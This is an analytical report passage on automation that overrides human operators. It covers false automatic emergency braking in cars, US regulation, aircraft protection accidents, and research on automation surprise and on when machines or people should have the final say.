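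A hard stop also needs an escalation route, a way for the clinician to get a justified order through. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives consulting a pharmacist or a medical specialist as an example. The Philadelphia alert had such a route but still caused delays, because the doctor had to place the call, and the patient went without the drug if the doctor forgot. Strom suggested simplifying the process. After the trial, the two hospitals relied on a system in which a pharmacist calls the doctor when both drugs are ordered.

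The Shanghai hospital chose the opposite default for its middle level. If the pharmacist does not respond within 30 seconds, the software issues the prescription. This prevents a distracted pharmacist from delaying treatment, but it lets through prescriptions that nobody has checked. Pharmacists ran out of time on 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to them in 2024, and 221 of those were issued.

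## Cars that brake for obstacles that are not there

A driver whose car brakes for no reason has about a second to respond, while the Philadelphia doctors had time to telephone a pharmacist when the alert blocked an order. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a car's sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not braked hard enough or at all. IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 carmakers have kept a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 lb (4,536 kg) sold in the United States. False activations therefore happen to ordinary drivers, who have no training for them.

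### From a detection to a braking command

A camera, a radar or both scan the road ahead. The software picks out objects in the car's path and estimates how far away each one is and how fast the car is closing on it. From these it calculates a time to collision:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

If a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and another is stationary 20 metres ahead, the time to collision is 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.3 seconds. The software sounds a warning when this time falls below one threshold and applies the brakes when it falls below a second, shorter one.

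The braking threshold has to rise with speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The table assumes hard braking at 8 m/s² (about 0.8 g) on a dry road, towards a stationary obstacle.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time to collision when braking must start |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 6 m | 0.6 s |
| 54 km/h | 14 m | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 1.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.7 s |

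In the example, the car has 6 m to spare, so its software has 0.4 seconds to decide whether to brake. At 100 km/h, the software must decide while the obstacle is still nearly 50 m away and appears smaller in the camera image.

At higher speeds, automatic braking can also conflict with a driver's intention to steer. Steering around an obstacle takes about the same time at any speed. For example, moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds. At 80 km/h, a driver can start steering around a stopped car half a second after it has become too late to stop by braking. Software that waits to see whether the driver steers will therefore brake too late to stop, while software that doesn't wait will sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes.

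### How a shadow becomes a stopped car

The formula gives the same answer whatever the sensors have detected. A sign above the road is stationary, so the car approaches it as fast as it would approach a stopped vehicle. A radar that measures distance and speed well but height poorly may place the sign in the car's lane. At 20 m and 15 m/s, the calculated time to collision is again 1.3 seconds. A steel plate in the road can return a strong radar echo from the same distance, and a camera system may mistake the dark edge of a shadow for an object.

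In each of these cases the car calculates correctly from a false detection, much as the computers on Qantas 72 responded to an altitude labelled as an angle. In the case of the driver about to change lanes, the obstacle is real and the sensors have measured it correctly. The fault is in the rule, which does not account for what the driver is about to do. Ignoring all stationary objects would remove many false activations, but the car would then also ignore stopped traffic.

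*2021 Honda Accord Complaint* (vindecoder.site, 2026) reproduces an owner's complaint to the American road-safety regulator about a car that brakes suddenly at two places in the owner's town where a bridge casts a dark shadow on the road. The owner wrote that a following car had nearly hit the Honda at one of them. Nobody has verified the account, but braking that recurs at the same two places suggests a consistent misreading more than a loose connection or a passing electrical fault.

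### One second to overrule the brakes

False braking counts as an override when the driver is controlling the speed and is right to keep going. The driver is commanding the car with the accelerator, and the car brakes instead. When cruise control is setting the speed, the driver has handed that task to the car, so unwanted braking is a failure to do the task properly, much like JetBlue 1230's dive while its autopilot was flying.

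Most AEB systems, like Boeing's aircraft, have soft limits. The driver can usually cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator firmly or steering away. The driver is therefore better placed than Sullivan was, but has to realise that the braking is false and then press the accelerator, which people learn not to do in an emergency. A startled driver may well brake instead.

The delay in cancelling false braking matters mainly because of the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the one in front brakes falsely at 8 m/s². The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. If the front driver cancels the false braking after one second and holds the remaining speed, the gap between the cars shrinks by 12 m. If cancelling takes two seconds, the gap shrinks by 24 m. If the cars start 20 m apart, the two-second delay leads to a collision.

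### What federal investigators found

The largest American investigation of false emergency braking covers roughly 3 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords from model years 2017 to 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded it in April 2024 to an engineering analysis, the more thorough of its two stages. By then owners had sent the agency 1,294 complaints, alleging a crash in 31 of them and an injury in 50. With Honda's records included and duplicates removed, the totals were 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the investigation.

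Honda suggested that some owners did not adequately understand the system and its limitations, but many owners reported that dealers either could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both accounts may be true. The computers at Bilbao also behaved as Airbus had designed them to, but the design was wrong for the situation. A dealer's test that finds no broken part is therefore weak evidence that the braking was justified.

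NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a smaller investigation, covering an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA reviewed 475 reports, or 1.6 for every thousand vehicles, and three alleged a crash. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a page on the website CarComplaints, lists the case as pending, with no recall. The rate was similar for the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, with 187 reports from 101,066 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). These rates leave out drivers who never complained and may include some who did not notice a real hazard.

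Tesla owners complained far more often, about a different function. Their cars slowed without cause while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA counted 25,900 reports, about 37 per thousand cars, but identified no collisions. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, often in sunshine on a fast road with shadows across it.

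NHTSA treats this "phantom braking" as separate from AEB, and most of it did not override the driver, who had handed over control of the speed. It is still the best evidence on how well pressing the accelerator counters unwanted braking. The drivers who complained had typically pressed it, and none of the cars stopped completely or left its lane. But the braking was milder than an emergency stop, since losing 15 mph over two seconds is about 0.34 g, less than half the 0.8 g in the calculations above. The Honda complaints suggest that pressing the accelerator works less reliably when the car brakes hard.

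Some of the Tesla data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla's software updates in February and March 2022 addressed some of the unwanted braking. Incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity had increased complaints in 2022, so the fall overstates the improvement, but publicity probably does not explain the whole fall. NHTSA closed the case without acting against Tesla, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but said this was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect.

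### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

Two months later, journalists drew attention to two fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped completely. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). At about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Model 3 was standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the 43-year-old driver. Shortly after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup truck ran into the back of a 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. That driver also died.

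Tesla's filings say a driver-assistance system was verified as engaged in both cars, and give their speed as zero. Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* says "engaged" here means within 30 seconds of the impact. A car can brake to a stop and stay there for some time within 30 seconds, so the filings do not establish that the system was still in control when the car stopped, or that it caused the stop.

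False braking is one possible explanation. A driver could also have stopped the car, a mechanical or electrical fault could have disabled it, or the system could have stopped it because the driver was not responding. In that last case, stopping might have been the right decision, even though it is dangerous to stop in a live lane. Without the redacted text, we cannot confirm that either crash involved false braking, let alone that the system overrode a correct command. But the earlier investigation provides little reassurance about these crashes, because it covered only 2021 and 2022 models and the cars it examined had kept moving.

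### Crashes prevented and crashes missed

AEB prevents far more crashes than investigators have linked to its mistakes. The best recent estimate comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. In 2025 it reported that AEB had made cars 46 per cent less likely to run into the one ahead in model years 2015 to 2017, and 52 per cent less likely in model years 2021 to 2023. Its analysts linked carmakers' records of which vehicles had AEB to police crash reports from several states, then compared vehicles with and without it. To allow for how much each group was on the road, they used crashes that AEB should not affect, such as being hit from behind.

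False braking can bias this method, because the crashes it uses for comparison are those in which a car is hit from behind. If AEB sometimes brakes for nothing and the car behind runs into it, cars with AEB will have more of these crashes, which would make the system look slightly better than it is. The error is unlikely to be large. Suppose that, without AEB, only one in a thousand of the 3 million Hondas would have run into another vehicle. Halving those 3,000 crashes would prevent 1,500, compared with 47 alleged crashes from false braking. Owners will not have reported every crash from false braking, but they would have to have left out the great majority for the true number to reach 1,500.

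The systems also miss real dangers. In November 2026 the American motoring organisation AAA published tests of four 2026 models with AEB designed to work at intersections. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that all four avoided a collision in the standard left-turn tests. When another vehicle turned into the test car's path instead, three of the four hit it. Four models are too few to represent the whole market, but the results suggest that passing a standard test is a poor guide to performance in a slightly different manoeuvre. An oncoming car that turns is in the lane only briefly, and its distance and closing speed change quickly, so a time to collision based on its current movement is unreliable.

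### The American rule

In May 2024 NHTSA made automatic emergency braking compulsory on new light vehicles. The regulation, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), requires the system to work at speeds up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In tests, the car must stop without touching a stationary vehicle from any speed up to 80 km/h when the driver does nothing. Between 70 and 100 km/h, it must also stop without contact when the driver brakes only moderately, at about 0.4 g.

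The rule has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight:

- The car drives over a steel plate, 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, of the kind that covers roadworks.
- The car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles standing 4.5 m apart.

To pass, AEB must add less than 0.25 g to whatever braking the driver applies. That limit allows some noticeable false braking. A car that steadily loses 10 mph over three seconds, at the mild end of what Tesla drivers described, is slowing at only 0.15 g. The test conditions also exclude overhead signs, bridges, rain and driving towards a low sun. A car could pass both tests and still brake under a bridge like the ones in the Honda owner's town.

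That owner would not be able to turn the system off, either. The rule forbids carmakers from providing a control that reduces AEB below the required performance, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing, low-range four-wheel drive and cases where another system would interfere with AEB. AEB must normally return to its default setting each time the driver starts the car. These limits stop a driver from disabling a valuable protection after one false alarm and forgetting about it. They also leave the driver with only the accelerator and steering wheel to counter false braking, and the rule does not require AEB to yield to either. The rule does allow AEB to yield, because the accelerator is released in the main tests once the warning sounds.

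Carmakers have argued that the rule will cause more false braking. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024) reports objections from Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen, the supplier Bosch and several trade groups to the high test speeds and strict requirements. They have a commercial interest in a weaker rule, but their argument fits the stopping distances above, since a car that must stop from a higher speed has to start braking earlier, on less certain evidence. Better sensors and software might still make up the difference. NHTSA's reply to petitions against the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but kept the requirement to avoid contact.

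The rule is still due to apply from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed a delay until September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

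Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that the group found the decision especially hard to understand when the same department was speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. Because nearly all new cars already have some form of AEB, the delay would mainly postpone better performance at high speed and in the dark. NHTSA has asked the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, and will accept comments for 60 days after the proposal is officially published.

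## What the cases share and where they differ

A driver can usually cancel false braking by pressing the accelerator. The pilots of Lufthansa 2904 could not deploy their spoilers, and the pilots of Ethiopian 302 used the correct switches but still crashed. The table compares the cases. Times run from the function's first wrong action until it stopped or the harm was done.

| Case | Fault | Did the operator know of the function? | Sign that it was acting | Way to stop it | Time | Harm |
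|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS 751 | Rule | No | Changed mode label, moving levers | Autothrottle switch, or holding the levers | About 50 s | Aircraft destroyed, 8 serious injuries |
| Lufthansa 2904 | Rule | In outline | Brakes did not respond | None for spoilers and reversers | 9 s | 2 deaths |
| Iberia 1456 | Rule | Yes | Nose did not rise | Pushing the stick forward | A few seconds | Aircraft beyond repair, 25 injuries |
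| Qantas 72 | Data and rule | Yes | Nose dropped | Switching off one unit's air data beforehand | About 2 s in the first dive | At least 119 injuries |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Data | Yes | Rising strip on the speed display, then a dive | Switching off air-data units | About 55 min | None |
| Lion Air 610 | Data and rule | No | Trim wheel turned, nose dropped | Cut-out switches, or extending the flaps | About 9 min | 189 deaths |
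| Ethiopian 302 | Data and rule | Yes, from a bulletin | Trim wheel turned, nose dropped | Cut-out switches, then the hand wheel | Under 6 min | 157 deaths |
| Philadelphia drug alert | Rule | Yes | Pop-up message | Phoning a pharmacist | Varied by patient | 4 delayed treatments |
| False braking in cars | Data or rule | Varies | Braking, sometimes after a warning | Accelerator or steering | 1 to 2 s | 47 alleged crashes in the Honda investigation |

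### Software that met its specification

At Warsaw and Bilbao, the software did what its specification required. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that designers often responded to evidence of trouble by saying that a system had "performed as designed". This defends the programming but does not show that the design was safe.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises the view of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, that a system can be highly reliable without being safe, or the reverse. The A320's braking logic was reliable but not safe, since every part worked at Warsaw. The redesigned MCAS is closer to being safe without being highly reliable, because the aircraft can now tolerate a broken angle-of-attack vane.

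Leveson argues that every controller, human or automatic, works from a model of the process it controls, and that accidents often happen when the model and the process differ. ATR's rule treated a large drop in one engine's pressure ratio and fan speed as an engine failure. The A320's rule treated lightly loaded wheels as a sign that the aircraft was still flying. On Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX flights, false data made the model wrong. Leveson's explanation covers both bad rules and bad data, but it is too broad to help designers much in predicting which mismatch will cause the next accident.

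Comparing sensors to detect bad data would have prevented both MAX crashes, but it failed on Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829. Spare sensors help only if they are unlikely to fail together and the rule for combining their readings is sound. Each additional check also adds logic that can be wrong.

### Automation surprise

Researchers call it an automation surprise when an automatic system does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did. Woods and Sarter studied such events among airline pilots through surveys, incident reports and simulator trials. They found that pilots rarely discovered the problem from the displays. More often, pilots noticed the aircraft behaving strangely, and by then they might have little time to recover.

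According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The user has an incomplete understanding of how it works in different situations.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

SAS 751 and Lion Air 610 meet all three. At Bilbao, however, the pilots needed to know that a hard pull in a gust could activate stall protection early, not just that the protection existed, and they could not have calculated the forecast angle in the seconds before touchdown. The Philadelphia alert fits the pattern even less well. Clinicians received a plainly worded message that the order had not gone through and what to do about it, but treatment was still late.

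Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, attribute the MAX crashes largely to hidden software and missing training. They write that pilots and airlines "were never made aware of" the software's existence. This explains the Lion Air crash well but the Ethiopian crash poorly, since the latter happened four months after Boeing's bulletin. The Ethiopian crew knew enough to use the cut-out switches but lacked practice in a procedure that became physically harder as the aircraft sped up.

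The two main explanations for why automation surprises pilots are that they trust it too much and stop checking it, and that they check it but do not know enough to make sense of what they see. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) compares these explanations using a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands. Of those who described a recent surprise, 89 per cent had noticed it themselves, while a warning system had alerted only 7 per cent. Most said their trust in the automation had not changed, and only 38 of 180 named excessive trust as a cause.

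The paper concludes that the second explanation fits better. The evidence is suggestive, but pilots can report only the surprises they noticed, and few people readily call themselves complacent. Pilots most often blamed a malfunction, in 63 per cent of cases. The paper counts those answers as misunderstandings of the system, because aircraft systems are very reliable. That assumption may usually be right, but the Qantas 72 crew would have been correct to blame a malfunction.

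The right training for pilots depends on the explanation. If pilots are complacent, they need to monitor more carefully, but if they have trouble making sense of the situation, they need practice with ambiguous and contradictory information. The air accidents mostly support the second kind of training. Sullivan distrusted his instruments before the first dive, and the Lion Air captain who landed safely in Jakarta had compared his display with two others. Neither was complacent, but both still had to work out what the aircraft was doing.

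### Taking over in an emergency

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written long before these accidents, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to take over from a machine. She pointed out that designers who try to remove an unreliable operator still leave that person the tasks they do not know how to automate, including dealing with abnormal conditions. The operator needs more skill than usual in an emergency, but has had less practice because the machine does the routine work.

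Operators also need time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The crew of Lufthansa 1829 had nearly an hour to diagnose their problem, with help from technicians on the ground, while Sullivan had two seconds.

Loss of skill cannot explain every case. It may have contributed to the Lion Air crash, since the first officer's instructors had noted trouble with manual flying. But practice would not have released the spoilers at Warsaw, or made the Qantas elevators respond during the first two seconds of the dive. Bainbridge accepted that failures lasting only a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the system. Her example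 was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft. Qantas 72 shows that computer-controlled aircraft can also fail too fast for a person to step in.

Having more time to respond did not reliably reduce harm. The captain of Qantas 72 had almost no time, but everyone aboard survived, while everyone on Lion Air 610 died after nine minutes. The Qantas computers stopped commanding each dive within seconds, and the aircraft had ample height to recover. On Lion Air 610, MCAS kept moving the stabiliser, so the danger grew with time. At Warsaw and Bilbao, the automation interfered only briefly, but the aircraft had little runway or height left.

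An off switch may not be enough. On Ethiopian 302, the switches left the stabiliser where MCAS had moved it. Woods and Sarter describe a similar problem as a "bumpy transfer of control", in which automation compensates for trouble until it reaches its limit and then leaves the rest to an unprepared crew. They add that people have more information to process as a situation worsens, so automation that is awkward to manage adds work when they are least able to take on more.

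*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI systems that carry out tasks for people. It argues that overseeing such a system erodes the abilities that oversight requires, and recommends measuring how well people actually oversee it. The MAX case supports that recommendation, because Boeing relied on an assumed response time of three seconds although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

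### Should automation defer to people?

One response to these accidents is to give people the final say. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, reviewed 120 articles and produced fourteen design rules. The rule "Defer to People" requires that users be able to take full control, because they are responsible for what the system does. The paper cites the 737 MAX as a system that violated this rule.

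Jalaeian and colleagues also advise designers to use forceful interventions sparingly. They rank interventions by force, from displaying information through highlighting, recommending, interrupting and a hard stop to a takeover. The Philadelphia alert falls between an interruption and a hard stop. The lock on the A320's spoilers was a hard stop, and MCAS was a takeover. Practitioners tried the rules on several designs and gave feedback. This is evidence that designers can use the rules, but not that the rules prevent accidents, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for further testing.

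The MAX already had switches for stopping MCAS, so a rule that only requires an override would have allowed the design. The override also has to work in the time available and leave the person able to repair what the machine has done. Jalaeian and colleagues partly address this by requiring that people have the time and capacity to intervene.

Obeying a pilot's mistaken commands can also be fatal. Air France 447 crashed after its flight controls obeyed a pilot who held the nose up into a stall. The Hudson River landing might also have been disastrous if the flight controls had fully obeyed Sullenberger, who pulled the stick all the way back while flying more slowly than he realised.

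Shneiderman gives the example of pumps that let some hospital patients control their own pain relief by squeezing a trigger. A pump that delivered a dose at every squeeze could let a patient take a fatal overdose. The pump therefore blocks further doses for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and limits the total over one to four hours, though the lockout can leave a patient in pain for a few minutes.

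Shneiderman warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. He lists MCAS as excessive automation, and praises the lock that keeps thrust reversers closed until landing gear sensors show that the aircraft is on the ground. A lock of this kind delayed the reversers at Warsaw. It is still a reasonable precaution, but its value depends on how well the sensors detect a landing. Shneiderman's account of MCAS is also too simple. He writes that its designers believed it could not fail, but Boeing had simulated an unwanted activation and expected pilots to handle it.

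Jalaeian and colleagues' argument from responsibility is incomplete too. If it is unfair to hold people responsible for a machine they cannot control, one solution is to give them control, but another is to stop blaming them. Dobbe cites concerns that requiring human oversight can leave frontline operators blamed for failures they had little influence over. Whether an operator should be able to overrule the machine depends on which of them is more likely to be right and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

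Woods and Sarter criticise systems that offer only full automatic control or none, because a person who takes over loses the machine's help during a crisis. The fixes made after Bilbao and the MAX crashes avoided this problem by letting pilots counter the automation with the stick or control column, without first switching anything off.

### The remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Where engineers or regulators have used it | Cost |
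|---|---|---|
| Cross-checks between sensors | 737 MAX, and revised A330 software | Can fail if several sensors go wrong together, and adds logic that may contain faults |
| Limited authority | Redesigned MCAS | May be too weak when the danger is real |
| No repetition | Redesigned MCAS | May give no further help if the danger continues |
| Announcement | Revised manuals for the MD-81 and 737 MAX, collision warnings in cars | Takes training time, and people miss or ignore warnings |
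| Quick disconnection | Autothrottle on the MD-81, air-data units on the A320 | Removes the protection but not what it has already done |
| Withdrawal when data conflict | Redesigned MCAS, Airbus alternate law | Leaves the operator unprotected |

Limiting a function's authority can make it less effective. Boeing raised the original limit on MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour in a stall. A designer who sets such a limit has to accept that the function will do less in a real emergency, or show that the smaller movement is enough.

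It is easy to announce that a protection has activated, but pilots often miss the announcement. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which 30 to 40 per cent of changes in flight mode went undetected, even though a green box briefly highlighted each one on the main display. The pilots of SAS 751 missed a similar change. The Board of Accident Investigation describes the change as "indicated discreetly", while a passage quoted in Fear of Landing's *The Christmas Miracle* says that ATR activates "without special indication". Both descriptions are fair, because the label did change, but only as it would for a routine change of mode.

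Woods and Sarter argue that a sound played whenever the automation moves the trim would distract pilots most of the time, while an alarm with a fixed threshold often comes too early or too late. They propose feedback that grows stronger as the automation approaches its limits, and a specific indication when two agents are competing for the same control surface. The second proposal would have directly addressed the Lion Air crew's problem, since MCAS and the captain were moving the stabiliser in opposite directions. But the crew was also dealing with a stick shaker, conflicting airspeeds and radio calls, and Woods and Sarter warn against adding one new alarm after each accident.

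Withdrawing the protection has the most serious drawback. It keeps the computers from acting on false data, but a disagreement between sensors often also affects the pilot's instruments, sets off alarms and disconnects the autopilot. The pilot then has to fly by hand, perhaps with unfamiliar control responses, and is more likely to make the mistake the protection would have prevented.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sensors conflict on one flight in 100,000 and pilots make a dangerous pull on one flight in a million. If the two events were unrelated, an unprotected dangerous pull would occur on one flight in 100 billion. But if the confusion from a sensor conflict raises the chance of a dangerous pull on that flight to one in a thousand, unprotected pulls would occur on one flight in 100 million, a thousand times as often.

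Withdrawing a protection also works only when the computers can detect a conflict in the data. The frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 agreed closely with each other, so the protection stayed active until the crew switched off a unit. Designers can reduce the loss of protection by keeping some protections that do not depend on the doubtful data, as Airbus has done in alternate law on newer designs. They must then work out which data are still sound, and a mistake could cause another false activation.

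### Why investigated accidents are a biased sample

These cases cannot show how often protective automation is wrong, because investigators study accidents and a protection that works usually prevents one. If the computers stop a pilot from pulling back too far on the controls and the flight continues normally, there may be nothing to investigate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a protection activates 1,000 times and is right 990 times. If five of the ten false activations cause accidents and none of the correct ones does, investigators will see five accidents, and the protection will have been wrong in all of them. Someone who read only their reports would conclude that the protection was always wrong, although it was right 99 per cent of the time. The sample in this report is even more selective, since most of its cases were chosen because the person's command was correct.

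The Dutch survey shows that few automation surprises on ordinary flights lead to anything an investigator would examine. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) estimated from the survey that each pilot experienced about three a year. Fewer than 10 per cent of these surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. In one typical account, an aircraft started to turn back towards an earlier point on its route after the crew had programmed a new approach. Most of these events were not overrides, so the survey can't be used to estimate how often protections activate falsely.

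Selecting only accidents also leaves out the occasions when people rescue a machine. The Lion Air flight to Jakarta might have been recorded only in a short maintenance log entry if the same aircraft had not crashed the next morning. When the faulty Qantas unit sent false data in 2006, the aircraft did not dive, and the unit went back into service. Hollnagel and Dekker criticise learning mainly from failures, and argue that complex systems work because people continually adapt to gaps in the design. That is plausible but hard to measure, because few of these adaptations are recorded. Adaptation can also go wrong, as it did for the second of the two Lion Air crews who faced the same fault in the same aircraft.

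Knowing the outcome distorts judgements about individual crews as well. Woods and Sarter observe that reviewers who know what happened ask how anyone could have missed the critical piece of information. The table's column of ways to stop each function has this problem. Pressing the autothrottle switch would have stopped ATR, but that was obvious only to someone who knew ATR was acting.

The Philadelphia trial avoided much of this bias because the researchers chose the clinicians before anything had gone wrong, counted all their alerts and looked for harm.

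## When a machine should have the last word

Unlike in most of the cases so far, the machine was right on British European Airways flight 548. The aircraft, a Trident jet with 118 people on board, left London's Heathrow airport for Brussels on 18 June 1972. About two minutes after it began its take-off run, its stall protection pushed the nose down three times in 11 seconds. Someone in the cockpit then switched the protection off. The aircraft crashed near Staines 22 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

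### Two crews that defeated a correct protection

Older aircraft usually shook as they approached a stall, and their noses dropped when it began. According to the *Report of the Public Inquiry* (1973), published by Britain's air accident investigators, the Trident's more efficient wing largely removed both signs, so its designers imitated them with a stick shaker and a stick pusher, which forced the control columns forward if the pilots did not respond to the shaker. The shaker needed a high reading from only one of the two angle-of-attack probes, but the pusher needed both, because a false push is more dangerous than a false warning. Pilots could switch the pusher off with a lever if it malfunctioned.

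Flight 548 was climbing through cloud and turbulence, below its target speed. At 162 knots someone moved the lever that retracted the droops, panels on the front edge of the wings that let the aircraft fly slowly. The crew should have left them out until 225 knots. Retracting them raised the stalling speed by about 30 knots and took the aircraft straight to the edge of a stall. Within about three seconds the pilots faced several warning lights, the stick shaker, the stick pusher's first push and the autopilot's disconnection alarm. The inquiry tried this sequence in a simulator and accepted that the two front-seat pilots could not have identified the cause.

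The aircraft should have recovered if the crew had extended the droops again at any time before switching the pusher off, or had held the column forward after a push. Another Trident crew had recovered from the same situation in May 1970. Their shaker and pusher operated at about 1,000 feet after they took off from Heathrow. They gained speed, found that the equivalent panels had retracted, extended them and flew on to Naples. Unlike the crew of flight 548, they had good visibility.

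Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, crashed on approach to Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one person in a house. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) describes how the crew let the aircraft slow from about 180 knots to 131 in less than half a minute. The stick shaker started and the autopilot disconnected. Within half a second the control columns moved back, the opposite of the correct response. The nose rose, and the aircraft rolled left and then steeply right. The stick pusher acted three times in 16 seconds. According to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, the captain overrode both the shaker and the pusher.

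The wing had not stalled when the stick shaker started. FlightGlobal reported that the crew had set a switch for icing conditions, which made the stall warning activate at a speed 20 knots higher than usual. The FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022) reproduces the NTSB's conclusions that the captain caused the stall by pulling back on the control column and that ice had little effect on the aircraft.

Pilots can overpower a Q400's stick pusher, so it is a soft limit. An Airbus-style hard limit, working from correct readings, would probably have kept the same pull from stalling the wing.

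### A protection that waits for the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted or have lost consciousness in a tight turn. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Since 2014 many F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's path with the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes.

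*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. One pilot it saved was a trainee from an allied country who had lost consciousness under high g, according to Edwards AFB, whose test squadron had proved the system. Fighter Sweep reports that the automatic recovery in a student pilot's rescue began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that speed, a fighter can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds.

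Rescues of unconscious pilots are not overrides, because an unconscious pilot is not giving any command. They are strong evidence that the system is valuable, but weaker evidence that a machine should overrule a pilot who is awake and disagrees. A count of rescues also leaves out any times the system pulled up needlessly.

Engineers designed Auto GCAS to make such occasions rare. Hobbs and Li give its priorities, in order, as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts the system's purpose last. The system waits until after a pilot would normally have pulled up. A pilot who is flying low on purpose will nearly always have acted by then, so when the system activates, the pilot is usually not going to act. The pilot can still override it, according to Defence Blog.

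Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, that record is still consistent with a failure rate as high as one pull-up in 560. Even a rare error could frighten pilots into no longer using the protection. Hobbs and Li mention a pilot who predicted in a study that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off.

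### Accident rates with and without envelope protection

Airline statistics are more informative because airlines make so many flights. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) compares the latest generation of airliners, which have envelope protection, with the generation before. Over the ten years to 2025, the older generation had 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights and the newer one had none. At the older rate, 100 million flights would produce about six such accidents. The newer aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

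Envelope protection probably explains part of the difference between the generations, but the newer aircraft also differ in other ways, and Airbus has an interest in the comparison. The category leaves out accidents that were mainly due to a system failure, so a crash caused by a false activation might not count against the protection. Airbus also places the 737 MAX in the older generation, so the two MCAS crashes do not affect the newer generation's record.

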